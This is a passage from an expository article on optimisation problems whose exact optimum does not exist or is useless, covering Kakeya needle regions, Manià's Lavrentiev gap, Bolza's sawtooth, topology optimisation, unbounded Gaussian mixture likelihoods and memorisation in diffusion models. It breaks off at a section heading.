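Forbidding holes looked more promising. Cunningham and Schoenberg gave three constructions without holes, whose areas come arbitrarily close to 0.384, 0.332 and 0.284. The regions that approach the last value, (5 − 2√2)π/24, are stars with many points. Schoenberg conjectured that this value was the infimum for regions without holes, though he and Cunningham said they did not know whether the infimum was even positive. In 1971 Cunningham showed that it is zero, even for regions that also fit inside a circle of radius 1.

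A stronger restriction, that the region be *star-shaped*, does rule out arbitrarily small areas. A region is star-shaped if it contains a point O that can be joined to every other point of the region by a straight line inside it. Li (2025), in *An improved lower bound for star-shaped Kakeya sets*, reports Cunningham's proof from the same year that such a region has an area of at least π/108 (0.029), and raises this bound to π/98 (0.032). The area can't be arbitrarily small because the region must contain the whole triangle between each needle and O. If a needle passes far from O, this triangle is large. If all the needles pass through O, they fan out from it and cover at least as much area as a disc of diameter 1. Either way, sliding the slivers over one another adds area elsewhere.

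| Admissible class | Smallest region | Area or infimum |
|---|---|---|
| Convex | Equilateral triangle | 0.577 |
| Star-shaped | Unknown | Between 0.032 and 0.284 |
| No holes, inside a circle of radius 1 | None | 0 |
| All regions | None | 0 |

The most conspicuous features of Besicovitch's regions were their holes and long reach, but neither was essential. The area can be made small because thin slivers can overlap, and a restriction that still allows this overlap changes the construction but leaves the infimum the same.

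### The Lavrentiev phenomenon

The cycloid starts out vertical, so a class of curves with bounded slopes does not contain it. Excluding it hardly affects the shortest descent time. If we replace the first hundredth of the drop with a straight piece of wire, the steepest slope is 16, and the descent takes less than 0.0001 units longer. Curves of bounded slope can follow any continuous curve as closely as one likes, but this does not guarantee that the difference will be small in other problems.

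The Russian mathematician Mikhail Lavrentiev found in 1926 that this expectation can fail. Basilio Manià published a simpler example in 1934, which is to minimise

M(u) = ∫ (u³ − x)² u′⁶ dx, taken from x = 0 to x = 1,

with u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1. The curve u = x^(1/3) makes the first factor zero everywhere, so it scores exactly 0. Its slope is infinite at x = 0. Every curve of bounded slope with the same end points scores more than some fixed positive number, no matter how large the bound on the slope.

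The natural approximation to x^(1/3) is a straight line from the origin to the curve at x = h, and the curve itself after that. Only the straight part adds to the score, which is 8/(105h).

| End of the straight stretch, h | Steepest slope | Largest distance from x^(1/3) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.385 | 0.076 |
| 0.1 | 4.6 | 0.179 | 0.76 |
| 0.01 | 21.5 | 0.083 | 7.6 |
| 0.001 | 100 | 0.038 | 76 |

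As the curve approaches the optimum, its objective value gets worse, because shortening the straight stretch increases the sixth power of the slope much faster than it shrinks the factor (u³ − x)².

A short argument shows that no cleverer approximation escapes. A curve of bounded slope starts out below the curve (x/2)^(1/3), which rises vertically at the origin, and it must catch up with it at some point x = s, because it ends at height 1. Until then u³ is at most x/2, so (u³ − x)² is at least x²/4. The score up to s is therefore at least a quarter of the integral of x²u′⁶, and over that stretch the curve has to climb to a height of (s/2)^(1/3). Hölder's inequality, a standard bound on the integral of a product, shows that such a climb costs at least

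(3/5)⁵ / (16s), or about 0.0049/s.

Since s is at most 1, every curve of bounded slope scores at least 0.0049, and one that catches up early scores more.

Curves with bounded slope score best by staying low for longer. The curve x^0.6 scores 0.0323, and we can straighten its beginning to bound the slope while raising the score by as little as we like. The infimum for bounded slopes therefore lies between 0.0049 and 0.0323. At x = 0.1, the height of x^0.6 is only 0.25, compared with 0.46 for the true optimum.

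Capping the slope gives Weierstrass's problem a best curve, and as the cap rises, the best score approaches the infimum over all curves. In Manià's problem, each cap also gives a best score, but that score never falls below 0.0049, however high the cap.

An infinite slope is not enough to cause a gap, as the cycloid shows. Cerf and Mariconda review a theorem that rules out the gap whenever the integrand depends only on the curve's height and slope, not on x, and is bounded for bounded heights and slopes. Giovanni Alberti and Francesco Serra Cassano proved it in the 1990s for curves with one fixed end, and Mariconda proved it for two fixed ends in 2023. Cerf and Mariconda give an elementary proof of a special case. Wherever a curve is steeper than some large number k, they stretch it horizontally until its slope is k, and they squeeze a gentler part elsewhere to make room. Moving a piece of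 the curve sideways does not by itself change the integral if the integrand does not depend on x, but it does in Manià's problem, because the factor (u³ − x)² is zero only if the curve reaches each height u at x = u³.

The condition on bounded heights matters too. Cerf and Mariconda give an example in which x does not appear:

∫ (u′ − 1/(2u))² dx, taken from x = 0 to x = 1, with u(0) = 0.

The curve √x has a score of 0. Every curve of bounded slope has an infinite score, because 1/(2u) grows without limit near the origin while u′ stays bounded.

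Manià's gap also depends on the end conditions. Cerf and Mariconda point out that it disappears if we drop the condition u(0) = 0, since a curve can then start flat and join x^(1/3) later. A flat stretch adds nothing to the integral, whatever its height. Dropping the condition therefore closes the gap by admitting a trivial optimum, the constant curve u = 1, for which the integral is exactly 0.

### Numerical solvers and neural networks

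A computer can't search all curves, so the standard finite element method divides the interval into short pieces and considers only continuous curves that are straight, or otherwise simple, on each piece. These curves all have bounded slopes, so for Manià's problem the method can't produce a score below 0.0049, however short the pieces. Engineers often check a result by refining the division until the answer stops changing, but that check can mislead here because the answer settles at the wrong value.

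*Convergent adaptive hybrid higher-order schemes for convex minimization* (2021) cites a general theorem that a problem has a Lavrentiev gap exactly when standard conforming methods approximate the wrong minimum. A method is *conforming* if all its candidates belong to the original problem's admissible class. One remedy is to allow candidates outside that class. For problems in the plane, the Crouzeix–Raviart method divides the region into triangles and requires neighbouring pieces to agree only at the midpoints of their shared edges. It can overcome the gap for a broad class of convex problems.

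Comparing the two kinds of method can also reveal whether a gap exists. *Crouzeix-Raviart finite element method for non-autonomous variational problems with Lavrentiev gap* (2021) compares them on problems whose boundary values grow with a parameter λ. In one experiment, the two computed minima converged to the same value for λ up to 1 but remained different for larger λ. This is numerical evidence, not a proof, but the conforming method alone would not have provided it.

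Another approach is to alter the objective, as *An enhanced finite element method for a class of variational problems* (2016) does with a cut-off procedure. As a simple illustration, if the integrand in Manià's problem treated every slope above 16 as 16, the objective value of the approximation with h = 0.001 would be about 0.0013 instead of 76.

Some recent solvers use a neural network as the candidate curve or surface and train it to minimise the integral. Networks built from the common ReLU unit, which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise, also have bounded slopes, so Manià's gap applies to them. Adding units or training for longer can't remove it.

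Rezaei and Wojtowytsch (2026), in *The Barron-Lipschitz Energy Gap and Depth Separation Phenomena in Scientific Machine Learning*, studied shallow networks, which have a single hidden layer. They allowed unlimited width but required the total size of the weights, suitably measured, to be finite. For a large class of integrals that depend on position, height and slope, they showed that these networks get as close to the infimum as any functions of bounded slope. Manià's integral belongs to this class, so its gap is no larger for shallow networks than for functions of bounded slope.

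The two authors then constructed an objective with a new gap. It is the integral of u²/x³ from 0 to 1, plus the largest difference between the steepness |u′| and 1. A zigzag with slopes of 1 and −1 makes the second part zero, and if its teeth shrink quickly enough towards x = 0, the first part can be made arbitrarily small. The infimum for bounded slopes is therefore 0.

For shallow networks, the lowest possible score is 1. The zigzag reverses its slope infinitely often, but the slope of a shallow network of this kind can change only by a finite total amount, so it must have a limit as x approaches 0. That limit must be zero, because otherwise the integral of u²/x³ would be infinite. The steepness near the origin is then close to 0 instead of 1, which adds at least 1 to the score. The flat line u = 0 scores exactly 1, so it is optimal in this class.

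Rezaei and Wojtowytsch also found a gap in a problem closer to engineering, in which a thin elastic sheet fixed at its boundary can stretch, bend and fold. The sheet can sometimes lower its energy by folding along a circle. Deeper networks can represent this shape, but a shallow network cannot, because it can represent sharp folds only along entire straight lines. These limits apply even to a perfectly trained shallow network.

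## How mathematicians repair a problem without a good optimum

Weierstrass's curves, Newton's ripples and Besicovitch's slivers can always be improved further, so none of them has a best version. To prove that a problem does have an optimum, mathematicians usually use the *direct method*, which Benešová and Kružík (2016), in *Weak lower semicontinuity of integral functionals and applications*, trace to David Hilbert around 1900. The method proves that an optimum exists without finding it. When the proof fails, the step where it fails shows what a repair must provide.

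### The direct method

The method follows the traditional plan of showing that a minimising sequence converges to a limit whose score is the infimum, but only a subsequence has to converge.

Compactness gives the convergent subsequence. The claim about the score needs *lower semicontinuity*, which means that when candidates converge, the score of their limit may be lower than the value their scores approach, but never higher. The limit of a minimising sequence therefore scores no more than the infimum. Since it is admissible, it also scores no less, so its score equals the infimum.

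If each candidate consists of finitely many numbers, each confined to a closed interval, the class is compact. Curves and shapes have infinitely many degrees of freedom, so bounds on their size guarantee compactness only under a looser notion of convergence. In *A Game of Scales*, Braides (2026) describes the choice of that notion as a compromise. Under a looser notion, more sequences converge, but convergence gives less information about their limits. Lower semicontinuity is also harder to satisfy, because there are more sequences whose score might jump up at the limit.

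Weierstrass's problem fails because the class is not compact. His curves approach a step function, which is outside the class. A problem can also fail when the limit is in the class.

### Bolza's example

*Weak convergence of the sequences of homogeneous Young measures* (2018) credits the standard example to Oscar Bolza and Laurence Chisholm Young, the mathematician who called the implications of Perron's paradox devastating. The problem is to minimise

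J(u) = ∫ [(u′² − 1)² + u²] dx, taken from x = 0 to x = 1,

over continuous curves, with corners allowed, that satisfy u(0) = u(1) = 0. The first term is zero only where the slope is 1 or −1, and the second only where the height is zero.

A sawtooth with n equal teeth and slopes of 1 and −1 makes the first term zero. Its teeth are 1/(2n) high, so it scores 1/(12n²), which is about 0.0008 for ten teeth. The infimum is therefore 0. No curve attains it, because a curve with zero height everywhere also has zero slope and so scores 1.

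As n grows, the sawtooth curves approach the flat line, which belongs to the class. Their scores approach 0, but the flat line scores 1.

From a distance, a fine zigzag between two slopes looks like a straight line with the average slope, but its score is the average of the scores for the two slopes. The function (p² − 1)² is 0 at p = 1 and p = −1 and rises to 1 at their average, p = 0. A convex function's value at an average never exceeds the average of its values, so it has no such hump. Benešová and Kružík credit Leonida Tonelli with discovering in 1920 that convexity in the slope is the condition an integral of this type needs to be lower semicontinuous. Newton's 1/(1+p²) fails this condition, which is why fine ridges score better than a flat disc under his formula. Weierstrass's x²p² satisfies it, so his problem needs a different repair.

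A best curve can exist without lower semicontinuity. Benešová and Kružík note that u = x is optimal, with a score of 1/3, if the slope must lie between −1 and 1 and the curve must end at height 1 instead of 0. It is the only curve that meets these conditions, since any other would need a slope above 1 somewhere.

### Restricting the class

A cap on the slope gave Weierstrass's problem a best curve, but it does not give Bolza's problem one. A cap of 1 still allows every sawtooth curve with slopes of 1 and −1. A cap of 1/2 raises the infimum to 0.5625, and the scores of sawtooth curves with slopes of 1/2 and −1/2 approach this value. No curve attains the infimum under any positive cap.

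Capping the slope fails because the curves improve their scores through rapid changes of slope, which the cap does not limit. If we instead cap how fast the slope can change, so that |u″| ≤ K for some constant K, every sequence of such curves has a subsequence whose slopes converge at every point. The scores along that subsequence converge to the score of the limiting curve, so a best curve exists.

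Requiring concavity, which repaired Newton's problem, also works here. A concave curve can rise and fall only once, and the best one is a tent with slopes of ±0.979. It scores 0.0816, slightly less than the 0.0833 of a tent with slopes of ±1. But a sawtooth with just two teeth scores 0.021, so the best concave curve's score is nearly four times as high. That doesn't matter if the application needs a concave roof, but it does if concavity was added only to make the proof work.

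### Penalising sharp turns

A penalty leaves the overall shape of the curve free but adds a term to the objective that discourages the feature preventing a good optimum. In Bolza's problem, one can add ε²u″² to the integrand, with ε > 0. Braides notes that a best curve then exists for every ε, and that for small ε it is a zigzag with teeth of a definite size.

The penalty rules out sharp corners, so the slope p must change gradually from 1 to −1. During the turn, the integrand contains (p² − 1)² for having the wrong slope and ε²p′² for turning. Since a² + b² is at least 2ab, the sum of these terms is at least 2ε(1 − p²)|p′|. Integrating this from one slope to the other shows that each corner adds at least 8ε/3 to the objective. The best corner adds exactly that much and is only a few times ε wide.

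If the corners are a distance δ apart and the zigzag swings equally far above and below zero, u² averages δ²/12. There are about 1/δ corners, so the total is roughly

δ²/12 + 8ε/(3δ),

which is smallest when δ³ = 16ε. One full zigzag, up and down, then has length

2δ = (128ε)^(1/3).

For ε = 0.000001 this is about 0.05, so the curve zigzags about twenty times. Making ε a thousand times smaller makes each zigzag ten times smaller.

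Braides presents this argument as a simplification, but Stefan Müller had already proved a formula of this form for small ε. Iuorio, Kuehn and Szmolyan confirmed it numerically in *Geometry and numerical continuation of multiscale orbits in a nonconvex variational problem* (2017). In their model, the two slopes represent two phases of a material, such as austenite and martensite, which form alternating layers. The penalty on curvature represents the energy of the boundaries between layers. A physicist can therefore hope to measure ε, and the zigzag is the intended answer.

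The same penalty is a poor repair for someone who wants a smooth, level curve. It selects one sawtooth out of infinitely many, and a smaller ε selects a finer one. The flat line becomes the best curve once ε exceeds about 0.44, but it still scores 1, as in the original problem. Any penalty needs a coefficient, including a penalty on how much a policy differs from its base policy, and the proof that an optimum exists also holds for coefficients that give the wrong optimum.

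Even a tiny penalty can settle a choice that the original objective left open. *Interfacial energy as a selection mechanism for minimizing gradient Young measures* (2018) treats a version of the problem with three favoured slopes, one negative and two positive. Without a penalty, a curve can stay near zero by combining the negative slope with either positive one. Under certain conditions on the slopes, the steeper positive slope almost disappears from the best penalised curves as the penalty parameter ε shrinks.

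### Relaxing the problem

Relaxation does the opposite of restriction and accepts the limits of minimising sequences as solutions. One version scores each curve by the lowest limit that scores can approach along sequences of curves converging to it. In Bolza's problem, this replaces (p² − 1)² with 0 for slopes between −1 and 1. The infimum stays at 0, and the flat line now attains it.

The flat line scores 0 in the relaxed problem because sawtooth curves close to it have scores near 0, but the flat line itself still scores 1 in the original problem. The ordinary limit of the sawtooth curves is flat, so it doesn't show that the good curves zigzag.

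Young kept this information by enlarging the class further. In his *generalised curves*, each point has a height and a probability distribution over slopes, and the average slope must match the rate at which the height changes. The score uses the average of (p² − 1)² over the distribution. Bolza's problem then has a solution with height zero everywhere and, at each point, slopes 1 and −1 with probability one half each. The average slope is 0, as a constant height requires, and both terms of the score are zero. Mathematicians now call these distributions Young measures. According to *A Modified Split Bregman Algorithm for Computing Microstructures Through Young Measures* (2019), distributions over at most two slopes at each point are enough for problems about a single curve, and the relaxed problem has the same infimum as the original.

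Nobody can draw a curve with two slopes at every point, but one can approximate the solution by alternating between the two slopes as finely as is practical. The finer the alternation, the closer the score gets to 0.

Relaxation does not help with Newton's problem when the only constraint is a height limit. Any profile can be given fine, steep ridges, so every profile, including the flat disc, has a relaxed score of zero and is therefore optimal.

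| Version of Bolza's problem | Best candidate | Score or infimum |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None: ever finer teeth | 0 |
| Slope at most 1/2 | None: ever finer teeth | 0.5625 |
| Concave curves | One tent with slopes of ±0.979 | 0.0816 |
| Penalty with ε = 0.000001 | About twenty zigzags | About 0.00016 |
| Penalty with ε = 0.5 | Flat line | 1 |
| Generalised curves | Height 0, slopes 1 and −1 in equal parts | 0 |

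The best candidate in each of the last four rows is correct for that row's problem, so choosing among them requires knowing what the curve is for.

### Stiffeners, holes and composites

Structural engineers met the same difficulty when they began optimising shapes by computer. In 1981 Keng-Tuno Cheng and Niels Olhoff looked for the stiffest elastic plate of a given volume whose thickness could vary across its surface between two limits. Their computed plates had ribs, or stiffeners, and each finer mesh produced more of them.

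The reason resembles Bolza's hump. A thin plate's resistance to bending is proportional to the cube of its thickness. If parallel strips covering half the plate are 1.5 times the original thickness and the strips between them are 0.5 times, the volume is unchanged but the average of the cubes is 1.75, so the plate is 75% stiffer along the strips. Across them it is only about 24% as stiff as before, because the thin strips bend easily. The computer can therefore improve the design by running ribs in the directions that carry the load and making them narrower and more numerous.

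In 1983 Frithiof Niordson optimised plates under a limit on the slope of the thickness. A plate's score depends on its thickness, so this limit restricts how fast the exploited quantity can change. In Bolza's problem the score depends on the slope itself, so a cap on slope fails and the corresponding limit is the cap on u″. Niordson's limit also helps to keep the model valid, since the cube rule assumes that the thickness varies gradually.

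*Topology optimisation* goes further and uses a computer to determine where to put material and where to leave holes. It usually minimises compliance, a measure of how far the structure gives way under a load, with a limit on the volume of material. Sigmund and Petersson (1998), in *Numerical instabilities in topology optimization*, explain that this problem generally has no solution, because replacing holes with more, smaller ones, while keeping the volume of material the same, generally makes the structure stiffer. In their example, designing a standard test beam on a mesh of 5,400 elements instead of 600 produces a much more detailed structure.

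A computer always returns some design because a finite mesh allows only finitely many arrangements of solid and empty elements. The element size therefore restricts the design, even though nobody chose it for that effect.

A limit on the *perimeter*, the total length of the outer edges and hole edges, makes the restriction explicit. A hundred equal round holes have ten times the perimeter of one round hole with the same total area, so the limit stops the subdivision. According to Sigmund and Petersson, Ambrosio and Buttazzo proved in 1993 that a best design exists under this limit. In the first numerical version, Haber and colleagues had to experiment with their algorithm's settings before it converged to designs that did not depend on the mesh.

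Engineers also use penalties, but one of the most common does not repair the problem. To avoid a search over all-or-nothing choices, they let each element have a density between 0 and 1 and make its stiffness proportional to a power of the density, often the cube. With the cube, an element of density 0.5 uses half the material of a solid element but has only an eighth of its stiffness, so intermediate densities provide little stiffness for the material they use. Sigmund and Petersson stress that this method lets engineers use ordinary algorithms but leaves the set of solutions nearly unchanged. It discourages intermediate densities but not fine detail, so *Numerical analysis of the SIMP model for the topology optimization problem* (2022) adds either a penalty on rapid changes of density or a filter that averages the density over a neighbourhood.

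Martin Bendsøe and Noboru Kikuchi chose relaxation in 1988. Their *homogenisation* method lets every point of the structure consist of a composite with microscopic holes, and calculates the composite's average stiffness in each direction, because stiffness can vary with direction, as it does in the ribbed plate. Later work showed that a family of composites made of layers within layers is enough to guarantee a solution when the objective is compliance.

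These designs contain large grey regions of perforated material, which are hard to manufacture. A designer can use them directly for a composite, but has to add a penalty or a restriction afterwards to get solid parts and clear holes. Solving the relaxed problem can still give the upper limit on the stiffness of such a design.

### Checkerboards

Many computed designs contain patches in which solid and empty elements alternate like the squares of a chessboard. Sigmund and Petersson report that Díaz and Sigmund (1995) and Jog and Haber (1996) traced these patches to an error in the numerical model. Engineers had at first taken them for an optimal microstructure, which was plausible because the theory predicts fine mixtures of material and void.

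In a checkerboard, neighbouring solid squares touch only at their corners, which can transmit almost no load in a real structure. The simplest finite element models describe the deformation of a square by the movement of its four corners, so two squares that share a corner are firmly connected there. The computed stiffness of the checkerboard is therefore too high, and the optimiser fills whole regions with the pattern. Newton's formula has the same weakness on ridged discs.

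One test is to keep the design fixed and recalculate its stiffness on a finer mesh, where each square contains many elements and the weak corners can deform. *Regularization of topology optimization problem by the FEM a posteriori error estimator* (2017) describes such a test for a checkerboard that had scored well on its own mesh of 8,192 elements. The finer meshes had up to 256 times as many elements.

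Correcting the modelling error does not ensure that an optimum exists. *PyHexTop* (2023) uses hexagonal elements, which meet along whole edges and produce no checkerboards. Without a filter, its designs still had thin members and changed with the mesh, yet they had the best scores. With a filter whose radius was a fixed fraction of the beam's length, the layout stayed the same on meshes of 60 × 20, 120 × 40 and 300 × 100 elements. Using such a filter means accepting a worse score in exchange for a design that does not depend on the mesh.

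A sufficiently strong restriction, such as a limit on perimeter, corrects both faults if the mesh is fine enough. A square metre of checkerboard with one-centimetre squares contains about 200 metres of edges, and halving the width of the squares doubles that length. Under a fixed perimeter limit, the area that checkerboards can cover therefore shrinks to zero as the mesh becomes finer.

Sigmund and Petersson advise against smoothing a finished design with image-processing software, because this hides the checkerboard without correcting the calculation. They are also wary of rules of thumb inside the algorithm, including an effective filter that Sigmund had proposed, because such a method "simply produces pictures that people want to see" and nobody knows which problem it solves. In *Filters in topology optimization*, Bourdin (2001) removed this objection for one kind of filter. He made the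 material's properties depend on a local average of the density and proved that the resulting problem has a solution, which finite element calculations approach as the mesh is refined.

Such a proof still takes the objective as given. If an engineer asks for the stiffest support for a weight that presses straight down, a vertical column is optimal, and so are several thinner columns with the same total width. A perimeter limit can rule out the thinner columns and leave one thick column, with no grey material or checkerboards. But the objective contains no sideways load, so the column may sway in a strong wind. *PyHexTop* can optimise a structure for several loads, but the engineer has to know that the wind matters and include it.

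## Training losses whose exact minimum is useless

A *loss* is the objective that training minimises. The candidates are functions, such as the one a neural network computes from its input, and a large network can approximate almost any function. For some common losses, one can work out by hand the function with the lowest possible loss, and it is useless. Training usually ends at a different function, often because of factors outside the loss, such as the network's structure or when training stops.

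### A likelihood without an upper bound

Statisticians often fit a model by *maximum likelihood*, which means choosing the parameters that give the observed data the highest probability density. The corresponding loss is the negative logarithm of the likelihood. Maximum likelihood works well for a single Gaussian, or bell curve. A Gaussian of width σ has density 1/(σ√(2π)) at its centre, so a narrower curve is taller. But if the curve is too narrow, the density at observations away from the centre falls almost to zero.

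A *Gaussian mixture* adds several bell curves together, with weights that sum to 1, to describe data that fall into groups. One wide curve can cover all the observations while another is centred exactly on one of them. As the second curve narrows, the density at that observation grows without limit, while the wide curve keeps the density at all the others above a fixed positive number. The likelihood is the product of these densities, so it tends to infinity.

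Suppose we model 100 observations, one of them at 0, with a single Gaussian of mean 0 and width 1. Moving 1% of the weight to a narrow Gaussian spike at 0 lowers the density at each of the other 99 observations by at most 1%, which multiplies the likelihood by about 0.37. A spike of width 0.001 multiplies the density at 0 by about 11, so the likelihood still rises fourfold. A spike one millionth wide raises it about 3,700-fold. The spike describes only one observation, and a spike at any of the other 99 would also raise the likelihood.

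*High dimensional Sparse Gaussian Graphical Mixture Model* (2013) credits Kiefer and Wolfowitz (1956) with pointing out that this likelihood has no upper bound. Tanaka (2007), in *Strong consistency of the maximum likelihood estimator for finite mixtures*, cites Day (1969) for the consequence that no maximum likelihood estimate exists. In practice, a fitting algorithm climbs from a starting guess and may stop at a local maximum without a spike. According to *Penalized maximum likelihood for multivariate Gaussian mixture*, spikes become more common with more dimensions and rarer with more observations.

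One remedy is to give all the curves the same width. Narrowing one curve to a spike then narrows them all. If there are more distinct observations than curves, at least one observation lies away from every centre, and the density there falls faster than the densities at the other observations rise. *Strong consistency of pseudo-likelihood parameter estimator for univariate Gaussian mixture models* (2025) cites a proof that maximum likelihood is then *consistent*, meaning that the estimates approach the true parameters as data accumulate. But real groups often differ in spread. A weaker restriction, which *Haussdorff consistency of MLE in folded normal and Gaussian mixtures* (2025) attributes to Hathaway, only limits how much the widths may differ.

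Ulf Grenander's *method of sieves* lets the admissible class grow with the amount of data. For mixtures, the estimates can still be consistent if the smallest permitted ratio between two widths shrinks towards zero as observations accumulate. Suppose the data fall into two groups and the model has two curves. If one curve becomes a spike of width σ, the other has to cover both groups. This lowers the log-likelihood by an amount proportional to the number of observations, while the spike raises it by only about ln(1/σ). With enough data the loss exceeds the gain, provided that the permitted widths don't shrink too fast.

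A penalty can have the same effect. Subtracting a multiple of 1/σ² for every curve from the log-likelihood makes it bounded, because n observations can raise the log-likelihood by no more than about n ln(1/σ), and 1/σ² grows faster as σ falls. Ridolfi and Idier proposed a penalised likelihood in 1999. *Consistency of the MLE under mixture models* (2016) credits them and Ciuperca with the first largely successful proof of its consistency, in 2003. Tanaka extended the result to penalties on the ratios of the widths.

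These results show that the optimum approaches the intended answer, which is stronger than proving that an optimum exists. They assume that the data come from a mixture of the chosen form, and they describe what happens as data accumulate. With only 100 observations, a minimum width of 0.001 ensures that an optimum exists, but the spike in the example still has four times the likelihood of the plain Gaussian.

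### A denoiser that copies its training data

A *diffusion model* generates an image by starting from random noise and removing the noise in small steps. Its main component is a *denoiser*, a network that estimates a clean image from a noisy one. Training adds Gaussian noise of size σ to a training image x to get a noisy image z, then penalises the squared distance between the denoiser's output D(z, σ) and x.

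If D can be any function, we can choose its output separately for every z. Any of the training images x₁, ..., xₙ could have produced z, so the expected loss at z is

w₁|D − x₁|² + ... + wₙ|D − xₙ|²,

where wᵢ is the probability that z came from xᵢ. Setting the derivative to zero gives

D(z, σ) = w₁x₁ + ... + wₙxₙ,

with each wᵢ proportional to exp(−|z − xᵢ|²/(2σ²)). The exact minimiser is therefore a weighted average of the training images, in which the images closest to z count the most.

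If images have a single pixel and the training set contains two of them, with brightness −1 and 1, the formula reduces to D = tanh(z/σ²). At z = 0.2, D is about 0.20 when σ = 1, 0.66 when σ = 0.5 and 0.9999 when σ = 0.2. Generation moves z towards D as the noise level falls, so a pixel ends at 1 if it starts above zero and at −1 if it starts below. Only a pixel that starts at exactly zero can end at any other brightness.

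The same thing happens with real images. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, describe a positive feedback in which the closer z is to one training image, the larger that image's weight, and the more strongly the next step pulls z towards it. The exact steps reverse the process that added noise to the training set, so they can only reproduce the training set. Kamb and Ganguli conclude that anything original in a diffusion model's output must come from its failure to minimise its loss.

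The training loss of a diffusion model has the right minimum when it is averaged over the true distribution of images instead of a finite sample. But Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, note that the exact minimiser on a training set keeps reproducing training images unless the number of images grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Even a greyscale image of 32 × 32 pixels has 1,024 dimensions.

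Copying also occurs in practice. Bonnaire and colleagues cite studies in which the image generators Stable Diffusion and DALL·E reproduced a non-negligible part of their training data. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) describes how a memorised prompt steers generation towards the training image paired with it, and proposes a way to intervene during generation, since most users of a model cannot retrain it. These systems mostly produce new images, though, and researchers disagree about why. *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* (2026) lists explanations including smoothness, the low dimensionality of the data, early stopping and the network's architecture.

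### Patches and architecture

Kamb and Ganguli studied convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image. Each output pixel therefore depends only on a patch of the input around it (*locality*), and shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount (*equivariance*). They derived the best denoiser under each of these restrictions.

With equivariance alone, the best denoiser generates training images and shifted copies of them. With locality alone, each pixel is a weighted average of the pixels at the same place in the training images, with weights that depend only on how well the surrounding patches match. Distant parts of a picture can therefore come from different training images. With both restrictions, a patch can come from any place in any training image, so the output is a mosaic of patches.

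Their simplest example has two training images, one all black and one all white, and patches of 3 × 3 pixels. The exact minimiser can generate only those two images. The local denoiser can generate any black and white picture in which the centre of every patch has the majority colour of that patch. Stripes two pixels wide satisfy this rule, but stripes one pixel wide do not.

To test the theory, Kamb and Ganguli trained two types of convolutional network on four standard sets of small images, including handwritten digits, clothes and faces. They started each trained network and the formula from the same noise and compared the resulting images. The median r², which is 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.89 and 0.96 depending on the network and the dataset. The formula has one adjustable quantity, the patch size at each noise level, which they matched to the trained networks.

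The formula also reproduces a familiar defect of networks trained on clothes, which sometimes generated trousers with three legs. Late in the process the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so one part of the picture can develop into a leg regardless of how many legs there are elsewhere. Locality thus excludes the copying optimum, but even the best local denoiser can make this error.

Many image generators also contain *attention* layers, which connect distant parts of an image. For one such network, the formula's median r² on 100 images was only 0.77, though still higher than the exact minimiser's 0.48. These networks often seem to turn a patch mosaic into a coherent object, which the theory does not explain. *How Do DiTs Denoise?* (2026) studies networks built mainly from attention layers and tests when attention selects useful context.

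The architecture may not be the only source of locality. *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* (Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence that it comes from the images themselves. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be alike, so the best guess about one pixel relies mainly on those around it, even if the network could use the whole picture. *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* (Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and Wood, 2026) puts both accounts, and an earlier one of Niedoba's, into a common framework. The formula of Lukoianov and colleagues and two versions of Niedoba's approximated a trained network better when the patches had soft edges, which gave distant pixels less weight rather than none.

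Niedoba and colleagues also cite an experiment in which networks trained on separate parts of one dataset produced nearly identical pictures from the same noise. The exact minimisers would have produced different pictures, because the two training sets had no images in common.

### Training time

Patches do not explain why a network that produces new images can start copying its training images if training continues. Bonnaire and colleagues trained networks on between 128 and 32,768 greyscale photographs of faces and generated 10,000 images at each of many stages of training. They counted a generated image as memorised if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest.

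In a network with 4 million parameters, picture quality stopped improving after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the training set. Memorisation began after about 300 steps per training image. By these figures, a network trained on 1,024 images produces good pictures without copying the training images between about 100,000 and 300,000 steps. With 32,768 images, this window extends to nearly 10 million steps. A network twice as wide reached both points in half the time.

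Larger training sets still delayed copying when every step used the whole set, so the delay does not arise only because the network processes each image less often. Bonnaire and colleagues attribute it to the shape of the exact minimiser. In the one-pixel example, the slope of tanh(z/σ²) at zero is 1/σ², which is 10,000 at σ = 0.01. As σ falls, the curve approaches the same step function as Weierstrass's arctangent curves do. Networks tend to learn smooth functions first, so for a long time they remain close to a smooth denoiser that hardly depends on the particular training images. Bonnaire and colleagues derived two similar timescales mathematically for a simplified network with a fixed first layer.

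They also distinguish this effect from a limit on capacity. If the training set is large enough for the number of parameters, the network can't represent the exact minimiser, so it never memorises, however long it trains. With a smaller set it can represent the minimiser, and only stopping training in time prevents copying. The number of training steps then restricts the result, as the element size did in the computer-designed beams, although nobody chose the element size for that purpose.

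Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, independently found that generalisation comes before memorisation, and recommended a stopping time that scales linearly with dataset size. Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, confirmed this scaling on 2,048 to 16,384 small colour images. When they varied the network from 3 million to 201 million parameters, the larger networks started to memorise sooner but produced better images before that point, so a simple ratio of capacity to data cannot explain the results.

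Marion and Wu think that early stopping and this scaling largely explain why large models do not copy. They think the more important open question is what a network learns before it starts to copy. They kept the type of architecture fixed, so their experiments provide no evidence about whether patches are the answer.

They also found that the usual measures of picture quality do not detect copying. These measures compare the distribution of generated pictures with that of real ones, and a copied training image looks like a real picture. As the network went from generating new pictures to copying, the measures gave almost the same values against the training set as against a separate test set. A developer who selected models by such a measure alone could select one that copies its training data.

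The randomness of training targets probably doesn't explain why networks stay away from the exact minimiser either. In ordinary training, the target for each noisy input is a single, randomly chosen training image, not the weighted average. In *On the Closed-Form of Flow Matching*, Bertrand, Gagneux and colleagues (2025) replaced the random target with the exact average in a closely related method, and the resulting models performed about as well as before, sometimes better. A network can therefore miss the exact minimiser in a useful way even when it is trained directly on the minimiser's outputs.

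Less is known about diffusion models conditioned on a prompt or other input. *Memorization and Malign Generalization in Conditional Diffusion Models with Random Features* (2026) describes their memorisation and generalisation as largely unexplored. These models have to work for conditions absent from training, and a theory of how they handle new images may not cover new conditions.

### Encoders that ignore their input

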